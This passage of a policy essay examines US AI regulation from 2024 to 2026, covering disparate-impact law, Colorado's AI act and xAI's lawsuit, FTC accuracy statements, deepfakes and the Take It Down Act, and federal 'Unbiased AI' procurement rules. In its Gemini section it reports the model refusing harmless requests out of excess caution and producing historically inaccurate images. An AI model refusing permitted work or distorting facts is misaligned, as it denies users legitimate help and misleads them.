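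But sometimes the records are right. If a job requires a nursing licence and fewer people in one group hold one, the filter has measured a real difference. Unequal access to nursing school may have caused that difference, but passing unlicensed applicants would not make access more equal and could hurt patients.

An employer can investigate by interviewing or hiring a random sample of the people the filter would reject and comparing their performance with that of the people it accepts. Few employers want to run that experiment. Without it, they see only the performance of people they hired, and a biased manager may have written the reviews.

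### What the Blueprint and Colorado's first law required

The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) treated a disparity as a reason to investigate. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Under this definition, a disparity that results from a justified requirement, such as a nursing licence, is not discrimination. The Blueprint advised developers to train on representative data, to look for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race, and to test for disparities before and after release. Elsewhere, however, the White House advised reducing disparities that conflict with "equity goals", a looser standard that supports the critics' suspicion that equal outcomes were the aim.

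Colorado went further and passed a binding law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing and education. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

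Neither text called for passing 50 applicants from each group, and federal employment law doesn't require it. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer can defend a test that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, though a rejected applicant can win by pointing to an equally good test with a smaller impact. The Act also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. So if A and B are racial groups, an employer with accurate, job-related records has a defence for passing 60 from A and 40 from B, and would probably break the law by setting separate cut-offs to pass 50 from each.

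### The case against disparate impact

In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set out the fullest version of the argument in its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The commissioners argue that nearly every rule affects some groups differently, so officials can accuse almost anybody of discrimination. They cite the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could identify a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group.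 Heriot says nobody has collected. The commissioners also argue that the business-necessity defence offers so little protection in practice that cautious employers monitor and adjust their racial totals, which means treating individuals differently because of race. They quote Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that disparate-impact rules place "a racial thumb on the scales".

They also have a point about measurement. When investigators don't know the race of a lender's customers, they often estimate it from surnames and addresses, and critics say this method has high error rates for minorities. The commissioners call the four-fifths rule suspect too. A ratio of selection rates can mislead in small samples. If an employer interviews three of five applicants from one group and two of five from another, the ratio is 0.67, and one different decision would make the two rates equal.

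The commissioners' alternative is to punish intentional discrimination and trust judges to detect false excuses. This works less well for software than for people. The media campaign group Free Press argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that most models that discriminate do so because of their data and design, not because anyone meant them to. The engineers who built the hospital software had not set out to neglect Black patients, so a court looking for intent would have found none. Comparing outcomes revealed the error, though the researchers then had to check how ill the patients really were. Heriot's point that disparities are everywhere is a good reason to require that check, but not to forbid comparing outcomes.

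The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, promised that the commission would "never" again impose disparate-impact liability, according to Compliance Alliance's *FTC Ditches 'Disparate Impact'* (2026). The FTC has reversed its position on AI in particular, since its staff warned companies in 2021 that selling or using racially biased algorithms could break the law against unfair practices. Other agencies have taken the same position, as the headline of American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* indicates. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that it is unconstitutional for the federal government to coerce employers into race-motivated decisions.

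These agencies have changed what they enforce, but they can't repeal statutes. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, while warning against liability that would push housing providers towards quotas. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, notes that the agencies' new policies leave that holding in place. Private plaintiffs can still sue. States can also sue under their own laws, which is why the administration targeted those laws next.

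### The December 2025 order

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws combined the competitiveness argument with the fairness dispute. He complained that states were forcing companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His one example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

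The quotation omits the word "unlawful", which came directly before the quoted words in Colorado's definition. With that word included, the law does not prohibit every difference in outcomes. Trump's concern still has some basis, because a developer who can't predict what a court will find unlawful may avoid any large disparity, including an accurate one. The word "may" in the order is therefore defensible, but the order gives no example of the law having this effect. There could hardly have been one, since the law had not come into force.

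"False" is also an awkward word for what a hiring filter produces. Its score is a prediction, which can be well or badly calibrated. The number of people to interview is a decision, and decisions aren't true or false. An employer could interview more people without changing any scores. The charge of falsehood fits better if a developer alters the scores so that they no longer match the evidence.

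The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the court challenges. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, which had to include any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require such alterations.

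Commerce's list was due by 11 March 2026, but it is unclear whether the department published one. The Justice Department's most prominent step was joining a lawsuit against Colorado in April. The FTC released only a proposed statement, on 1 July, sixteen weeks after its deadline. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the commissioners approved the nine-page document 2–0.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that people who use an AI system expect the best answer it can give, and that a company therefore deceives them if it secretly steers its system towards some other goal, even to obey a state law. In its announcement, the FTC said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs, and that federal law overrides a state law where the two conflict.

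By then Colorado had replaced the law that Trump complained about (Robbie Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The FTC also objected to the replacement. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the revised law states that AI companies can be liable for discrimination caused by their customers' use of a product, and the FTC thinks this could still tempt the companies to sacrifice accuracy.

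### Colorado's law and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's first AI law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 after technology companies complained about its cost, according to StateScoop. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. The company argued that building a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also claimed the law was vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated equal protection.

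The Justice Department (2026) joined on 24 April, relying on equal protection alone. It argued that a duty to prevent unintentional disparities pushes companies to take race and sex into account, and that the exemption for diversity openly permits discrimination. The exemption was easier to challenge, because since 2023 the Supreme Court has been very hostile to racial preferences meant to increase diversity. Scalia's argument supports the challenge to the general duty, but that challenge is weaker because a company can meet such a duty by finding better data, as the lenders did, without treating any applicant differently because of race.

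Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to pause the case while legislators reconsidered the law. A 27 April order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the old law or any replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies cannot be penalized for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

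The replacement, SB 26-189, dates from 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on telling people about decisions and letting them respond. According to Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a business must give notice when it uses software that materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against the applicant, the business must also explain in plain language what part the software played, and the applicant can have inaccurate personal data corrected. The Taiwanese journalist Yeh An-ting (2026) adds that applicants can ask for "meaningful human review", that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that until 2030 businesses normally get 60 days to fix a violation.

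In the hiring example, this right lets some of the ten people whom the records missed correct their records, and nobody has to adjust the totals. That is hard to describe as forcing a model to give false answers. But the right covers only facts, not opinions, predictions or scores, which leaves a large gap. An applicant can correct a missing degree but not a past manager's unfair rating. One person's correction also won't reveal that software underrates a whole group, which is the kind of fault the old law required companies to look for.

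The rules were still in draft when Colorado held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply (Jordan Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise is not binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules. Crenshaw did not expect the final version until shortly before January, so xAI's 28 days may not start until then. xAI's suit was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Jordan Mills, 2026).

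### Whether anti-discrimination law can compel deception

Critics of the FTC's proposal dispute both its legal reasoning and its account of how AI works. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, argues that a model has no neutral starting point for a developer to steer it away from, because developers produce its accuracy through training, tuning and instructions. It also denies that reducing bias generally makes a model less accurate. Early facial recognition systems were trained mostly on white men's faces and did badly on women and people with darker skin. Better training data narrowed the gap by making the systems more accurate for people other than white men. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, likewise rejects the idea that removing bias deceives anyone.

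These replies show that correcting for bias doesn't always distort the truth, but it can. When the records are accurate, the first row of the table applies, and a developer who alters the scores to shrink a real difference makes them less accurate. The FTC's case is strongest here, because a bank that bought a credit model as the most accurate available would have good reason to complain if the developer had given up some accuracy to narrow a gap between groups without saying so.

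Even then, federal law is unlikely to override Colorado's. Courts usually find a conflict when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. ZwillGen notes that the FTC would let companies avoid trouble by clearly disclosing that a system has other goals. Colorado doesn't forbid such disclosure, so a developer could reduce disparities, tell its customers, and comply with both laws. The FTC could reply that, even with disclosure, Colorado would still be pressing developers to make their systems less accurate. But Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938 and has never adopted a policy on the accuracy of AI. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC can't displace state AI laws that Congress has left alone. The FTC's own August statement on disparate impact notes that it does not preempt state law.

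EFF also objects on free speech grounds. It argues that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that vague threats would let officials pressure developers informally. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in 2024, when it said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. The FTC answers that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. That answer is convincing when a company has made a specific promise about accuracy, but much less so when officials infer the promise merely because the company sells a chatbot.

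The free speech argument also creates a problem for the administration's allies, because if building a model is protected expression, as xAI says, the FTC would have as much trouble policing a chatbot's slant as Colorado would. Neither argument works as well for the tools that Colorado's law mainly covers, which only rank job applicants or loan requests, because a court is more likely to treat their scores as part of a business decision than as opinions addressed to the public.

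ZwillGen proposes that the FTC rely on an older rule that requires companies to have evidence for their claims about a product. A developer that advertises the most accurate hiring filter on the market would have to show test results, including results for each group. The FTC could then punish a developer that secretly made its filter worse, or one whose filter never worked for half the applicants, without first deciding whether either had an ideological motive.

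## Misinformation, deepfakes and the charge of censorship

Republicans objected to officials judging the accuracy of online posts long before the FTC proposed to judge the accuracy of AI systems. They complained that "misinformation" had come to mean opinions the government disliked. Biden's officials used the word mainly for falsehoods and fakes. The term can cover at least four kinds of content, which call for different remedies.

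### What people mean by "misinformation"

| Kind of content | What is wrong with it | Can its message be true? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content | The claim is untrue, whether or not anyone meant to deceive | No | A chatbot invents a voting deadline |
| Deceptive synthetic media | People take a fake for a real recording | Yes | A January 2024 robocall that imitated Biden's voice and discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the primary |
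| Foreign influence operation | A foreign government hides its role | Yes | An October 2024 video of someone destroying ballots for Trump, which US agencies said Russians had staged |
| Lawful but disputed opinion | Nothing, in law | Often nobody knows yet | The theory in early 2021 that Covid-19 came from a laboratory |

Acting against false content requires someone to decide what is true. American officials have limited power to do that, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely by being false. The case concerned a man who lied about having won the Medal of Honor. An investigator trying to expose a fake recording or a covert operation, however, only needs to know who or what produced it.

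The theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory is the critics' best example of the danger of treating a disputed opinion as a falsehood. Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made in February 2021 and lifted the ban that May. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, though with low confidence.

A video can be both a deepfake and a parody. In July 2024 a YouTuber used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement, which he labelled as parody. California then passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes, and he sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October because it also restricted satire and other protected speech.

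### Labels and provenance under Biden

The Biden administration's main technical answer to synthetic media was provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it has been altered. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. Biden's AI order then told the Commerce Department to study how to mark and detect such content, and planned for agencies to label their own. In April 2024 NIST released four draft documents required by the order and began a series of challenges on distinguishing human work from AI output, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024).

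A camera or image generator can attach a record to each file and sign it cryptographically, so software can detect later tampering. A generator can also add a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. If a file has neither, an investigator can estimate whether it is real or synthetic by running a classifier, a program trained on examples of both.

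All of these methods can fail. A screenshot discards the signed record, someone running a downloaded model can often switch off its watermark, and classifiers make mistakes. Nor do these methods test whether a claim is true, so a genuine photograph of an old flood will pass as authentic even if the caption says it was taken yesterday. Provenance is therefore a weak remedy for false content. It is also a poor tool for censorship, because a label shows how someone made an image and leaves viewers to judge the message. The charge of censorship is more plausible if a platform hides everything that carries the label.

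In its 2024 volume on generative AI, NIST put these problems under "information integrity". It used "misinformation" for false or misleading content that people or systems spread unintentionally, including answers a chatbot invents. It used "disinformation" for content that somebody spreads to deceive or harm. Its examples included a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. NIST treated sexual images made without consent as a separate risk.

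Critics have some reason to object to NIST's definition, under which high-integrity information "distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion, and inference" and acknowledges uncertainty. Most campaign speeches would fail that test, though they are lawful. But NIST's guidance is voluntary and gives nobody the power to remove content. Its working group also limited itself to governance, content provenance, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents, so the guidance contains little on which political claims a chatbot should reject.

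### The censorship objection

On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that accused the previous administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation, and barred federal officials from suppressing speech in this way. The argument behind it is that officials who can't lawfully ban an opinion may still get a company to remove it, because the company depends on the government for contracts, merger approvals and lenient regulation. The person who posted it never learns that an official was involved and has no government order to challenge in court.

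AI makes this worry more serious. People usually notice when a platform deletes their posts, but if a developer trains a chatbot to avoid a theory, users may never discover that the theory exists, and one change to the model affects every conversation. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, makes a version of this argument in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. She cites a House subcommittee's conclusion that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded AI tools that governments and technology companies could use to shape opinion by "restricting certain viewpoints or promoting others", and that the NSF tried to hide its role.

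The subcommittee, part of the House Judiciary Committee, did find an awkward document in which a University of Michigan team pitched its NSF-funded tool as a way for platforms to manage misinformation by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The NSF replied that it had no role in anyone's content policies and that Congress had asked for research on deepfakes. Congress had required such research in a 2020 law, which Trump signed. But a tool that helps platforms decide which posts to remove goes well beyond detecting fakes.

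### What the House inquiries found

The House Judiciary Committee's evidence about social media is substantial. *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) describes a months-long campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon restrict posts, videos and books. The committee concludes that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies by the end of 2021 in direct response to White House criticism.

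Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have since confirmed part of this account. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the committee in August 2024 that officials had repeatedly pressed Facebook to remove Covid-19 content, including satire. Alphabet said in September 2025 that officials had asked it to take down videos that did not break its rules. But Zuckerberg also said that Facebook made the final decisions itself, and Alphabet said it had continued to set its policies independently.

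Critics of the evidence focus on that difference between pressure and coercion. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by two states and five social media users because they had not shown that officials were likely to harm them in the future. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials. Three justices dissented, saying the pressure on Facebook had been unconstitutional. The majority did not decide that question, so the ruling did not clear the officials. It did weaken the claim that their messages explained most of the removals.

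There is much less evidence about AI companies. In December 2024 the subcommittee published "Censorship's Next Frontier", a report on AI. As Hageman describes it, the Biden administration was pressing companies to "advance equity" and stop "algorithmic discrimination". Those were public policies, mostly about fairness. They may have made some developers cautious, but they differ from a private message asking a company to remove a particular book.

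In March 2025, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 companies for all their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The 16 were the companies that had signed Biden's voluntary AI commitments, so that is probably why Musk's xAI, which had not signed, received no letter. The commitments covered security testing, marking AI-generated content and research on bias, and contained no request to suppress political opinions.

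The committee does not appear to have published any message in which an official told a developer to change a chatbot's political answers. One may exist, since most of these contacts were private. For now, the charge against the AI companies rests largely on what officials did to social media platforms.

By 2026 the committee was also targeting foreign governments. Its Republicans accused technology companies of censoring Americans to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act (Lowe, *Big Tech Censors Speech to Comply With EU, House GOP Panel Says*, 2026). The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Reveals the Extent of the Brazilian Censorship Regime's Threat* (2026) accuses Brazil of making American platforms choose between obeying its removal demands and leaving the country. Coercion by foreign governments is easier to establish because court orders and fines are compulsory,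 unlike an angry email. But these reports mainly concern social media and don't supply the missing evidence about American officials and AI.

### NIST's unfinished revision

The White House applied the censorship objection to NIST in July 2025. In its AI Action Plan, it told the agency to revise the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to the framework's online edition.

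NIST had not done so by the autumn of 2026. In June, its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still offered the 2024 generative AI volume. In August, NIST was still describing a revised version of the framework as "in progress", and said it would update the NIST Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions, only after finishing the revision. It announced no new edition when it updated its main AI page on 30 September, fourteen months after the instruction, and none seems to have followed since.

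The White House's instruction names NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), but the text seems to contain neither "misinformation" nor "climate change". It recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, have a diverse team inform decisions about risk, and assess the environmental impact of training models. Following the instruction literally would therefore remove the passages on diversity and little else. Most of what NIST has written about misinformation is in the 2024 volume, which the White House did not name.

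Although that volume is voluntary, editing it could have legal effects. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI volume or a similar recognised framework. If NIST deleted the chapter on information integrity, a company could use the defence in Texas without having addressed that subject.

NIST can change vocabulary quickly when it only has to edit a web page. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order adopting the term "super intelligence", and by the next day NIST's page described an "SI Program" that evaluates "SI". The framework is harder to rewrite, and the process NIST used for the original, with three workshops and two public drafts, may partly explain the delay.

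### The Take It Down Act

While the White House was trying to remove "misinformation" from federal guidance, Trump signed a law that requires platforms to take down some deepfakes. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 also makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or synthetic. Only two members of the House voted against it, and Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, call its passage a resounding display of bipartisan cooperation.

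The law's second part took effect on 19 May 2026. It requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) advises platforms to give each request a tracking number so that victims can follow it.

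This is a stronger power over content than any that Biden's officials had over misinformation. The law avoided most of the dispute because it depends on whether the person shown consented, not whether the image is true. A platform can't comply by labelling a fake, because the label would not undo the harm to that person. When it announced enforcement, the FTC (2026) said that the Act "empowers families" and helps to protect children. The law does not cover a fake recording of a candidate's speech, even if it misleads many voters.

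Digital rights groups, including EFF, still warned that people could use the removal rule for censorship. A platform has two days to check a request. It risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so deleting first is the safest choice. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives users no formal way to contest a mistaken removal. Trump added to the concern in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The Act doesn't cover ordinary insults or political criticism, but an overworked platform, or its software, could grant an invalid request without checking it closely.

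### Court evidence and foreign influence

The Action Plan also treats deepfakes as a danger to the courts. A forged recording could get an innocent defendant convicted, and a guilty defendant could dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. The White House recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a voluntary forensic benchmark, and asked the Justice Department to consider guidance for agencies that hold hearings, modelled on a draft federal rule of evidence.

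Under that draft rule, a party who says AI fabricated a recording must first offer enough evidence to support the claim. The other side must then show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Judges already decide what to admit as evidence, so the censorship objection is weak here. The technical work is much the same as the detection research that Biden ordered.

The administration still treats foreign influence as a security matter, but only in part. The Commerce Department told CAISI in June 2025 to assess "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", and the centre has since tested Chinese models for the Chinese government's narratives. Earlier that year, however, the administration had disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda. Officials said such work had been used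 against Americans' speech. Federal testers now examine what Chinese chatbots tell American users, but the government has fewer people looking for Chinese agents who use American models to write posts under false names.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain made a similar change without an American-style fight over censorship. It renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, days after it and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. At the same time, the government announced a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

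Dropping bias and disinformation from the institute's work mattered less in Britain because other institutions still had legal powers over them. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made it an offence to send a knowingly false message intended to cause non-trivial harm, and it requires platforms to deal with foreign interference. Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees the platforms' duties under the Act. The United States has no equivalent, so when NIST or NSF stops work on misinformation, no other federal body has a clear duty to take it over.

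The British institute also continued some work on the subject. In December 2025 its researchers and academic colleagues published a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with chatbots. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. NIST had called a similar problem a risk to information integrity, but the researchers presented their work as a study of persuasion.

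## "Ideological bias" in federal purchasing rules

Trump barred officials from suppressing speech in the name of fighting misinformation, but he also told them to judge whether the language models they buy are truthful and neutral. Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025 limits agencies to models that meet these two conditions, called the "Unbiased AI Principles". OMB, GSA and the Pentagon have since turned the principles into documentation requirements and contract terms, and the wording has changed considerably.

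### The two principles

The first principle, truth-seeking, applies when a user asks for factual information or analysis. The model must answer truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan and forbids them to "manipulate responses" to promote "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

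DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. The definition in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the text of the order, covers four things:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output
- incorporating concepts like critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
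- discriminating by race or sex

Distorting facts and discriminating are faults whatever a person's politics. The list of concepts is harder to apply. Psychologists study unconscious bias, for example, and companies run training courses about it. Trump did not say whether a model "incorporates" the concept by explaining it, by using it in an answer or only by endorsing it.

He gave three examples of models that had gone wrong. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

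### What happened with Gemini

The order doesn't name a company, but its first example matches Google's chatbot Gemini. At the start of February 2024, Google added a feature to Gemini for generating images of people. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of Black Vikings, a female pope and, most embarrassingly, Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google switched off images of people on 22 February.

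Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the failure on Google's blog the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players or a person walking a dog may well want a range. But it had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests, which may explain the refusals in Trump's second example.

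The nuclear example also resembles a Gemini answer from the same month. According to the BBC, Gemini's answer was that misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, is never acceptable, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Jenner said she would not mind being misgendered in that situation.

Trump and Google agree on part of the cause. Trump wrote that the image model was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", and Raghavan accepted that Google had trained it to show variety. But Raghavan described the loss of accuracy as an oversight. The neutrality principle applies only when developers "intentionally encode" a partisan or ideological judgement, and Google intended to vary the dog walkers but not the German soldiers. The truth-seeking principle fits the soldiers better because it does not mention intent.

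The rules apply only loosely to image generators. Trump defined a language model as one that answers in natural language, and OMB later told agencies to apply its guidance to image tools "where practicable".

### A ban that disclosure can satisfy

The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The "prompted by" exception means that a model can give a one-sided answer when, for example, a speechwriter asks for the best arguments against gun control.

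The second half makes what looks like a ban on slant partly a duty to disclose it. If a developer instructs its model to favour one side of a dispute and publishes the instruction where any user can find it, the judgement is arguably "readily accessible" and the developer has complied. Trump's directions to OMB support this reading. He described the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", and told OMB to let vendors meet it by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Vendors would not normally have to hand over the model's weights.

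An official could still reject a slanted model whose developer had disclosed everything, because the disclosure exception applies to the sentence about developers' intentions but not to the sentence against "ideological dogmas." Disclosure also does not excuse a false answer. It is also unclear who has to see the documents. The exception refers to the end user, who might be a clerk in a benefits office, but vendors usually send their paperwork to a contracting officer.

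### How OMB applies the order

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, memo M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. The memo repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves out the phrase "such as DEI".

Under the memo, an agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things: 

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
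- guides for users
- a way for users to send feedback about answers that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this, and an email inbox is enough for the fourth item. A vendor can meet the minimum without reporting any test for political slant.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it, for example because the public will use the chatbot. It might request the system prompt, a description of the content filters, or the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal government, such as Colorado's or the European Union's, and the developer would have to disclose any such changes.

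Agencies must also give their employees a way to report answers that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to fix a problem, the agency can terminate the contract. Under Trump's order, a vendor that has had a reasonable period to correct the fault and hasn't done so must then pay for removing the system. OMB told agencies to describe the required disclosures in their contracts as "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes termination easier to defend. That label could also expose a vendor to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from companies that obtain payment through materially false statements.

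The memo has large exemptions. It does not bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. Agencies that download a model under a free open-source licence need only check it themselves. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director renews it, but the order has no end date.

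### The GSA clause in three versions

GSA had to turn the principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a forbidden dogma and asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. It was also stricter than the order in one respect, because it left out the exception for judgements that users ask for or can easily find, so a vendor could not have made a deliberate slant acceptable by disclosing it.

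In June GSA removed the reference to diversity policies from its proposed clause but tightened contractors' duty to comply. Contractors would have to "ensure" that a model complied and could no longer cite normal commercial practice as a defense, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes a new list of ways in which contractors must not insert ideology, including through the choice of training data, system prompts and the reference documents that a model consults before answering.

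The October version has no such list. According to Will, a contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. This is a milder form of the truth-seeking principle. The new version drops the duty of neutrality but still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content".

| Term | March 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
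|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Factual accuracy | Required | Required | Required |
| Neutrality | Required; names diversity policies | Required; no ideology named | No separate duty |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal them | At any time; revealed if used to justify action against the contractor | Allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
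| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removal after termination | Reasonable costs | Capped by the contracting officer | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

Companies and civil liberties groups both asked for changes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, wanted GSA to limit the principles to "commercially reasonable efforts" and to recognise that the government shares responsibility for how it uses a model. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. A coalition of contractors told GSA that its members "cannot as a general matter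 guarantee model neutrality".

EPIC (2026) and three other groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), EFF and Upturn, asked GSA to delete the principles. They had already won another change in June, when GSA dropped the March draft's ban on models refusing government requests because of the vendor's own policies.

The final clause dropped most references to the principles. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had criticised the order on advanced AI, responded with "Hallelujah" and said the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought the shorter text reduced the room for political misuse but did not eliminate it. Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles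 on request.

GSA's October clause may solve its problem with industry but conflict with the president's order. Trump told every agency to require compliance with both principles in its contracts, and the clause explicitly requires only one. GSA could argue that its right to test for ideological content covers the other, neutrality. An agency that wants a firmer promise of neutrality would need to add its own language.

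### The Pentagon's templates

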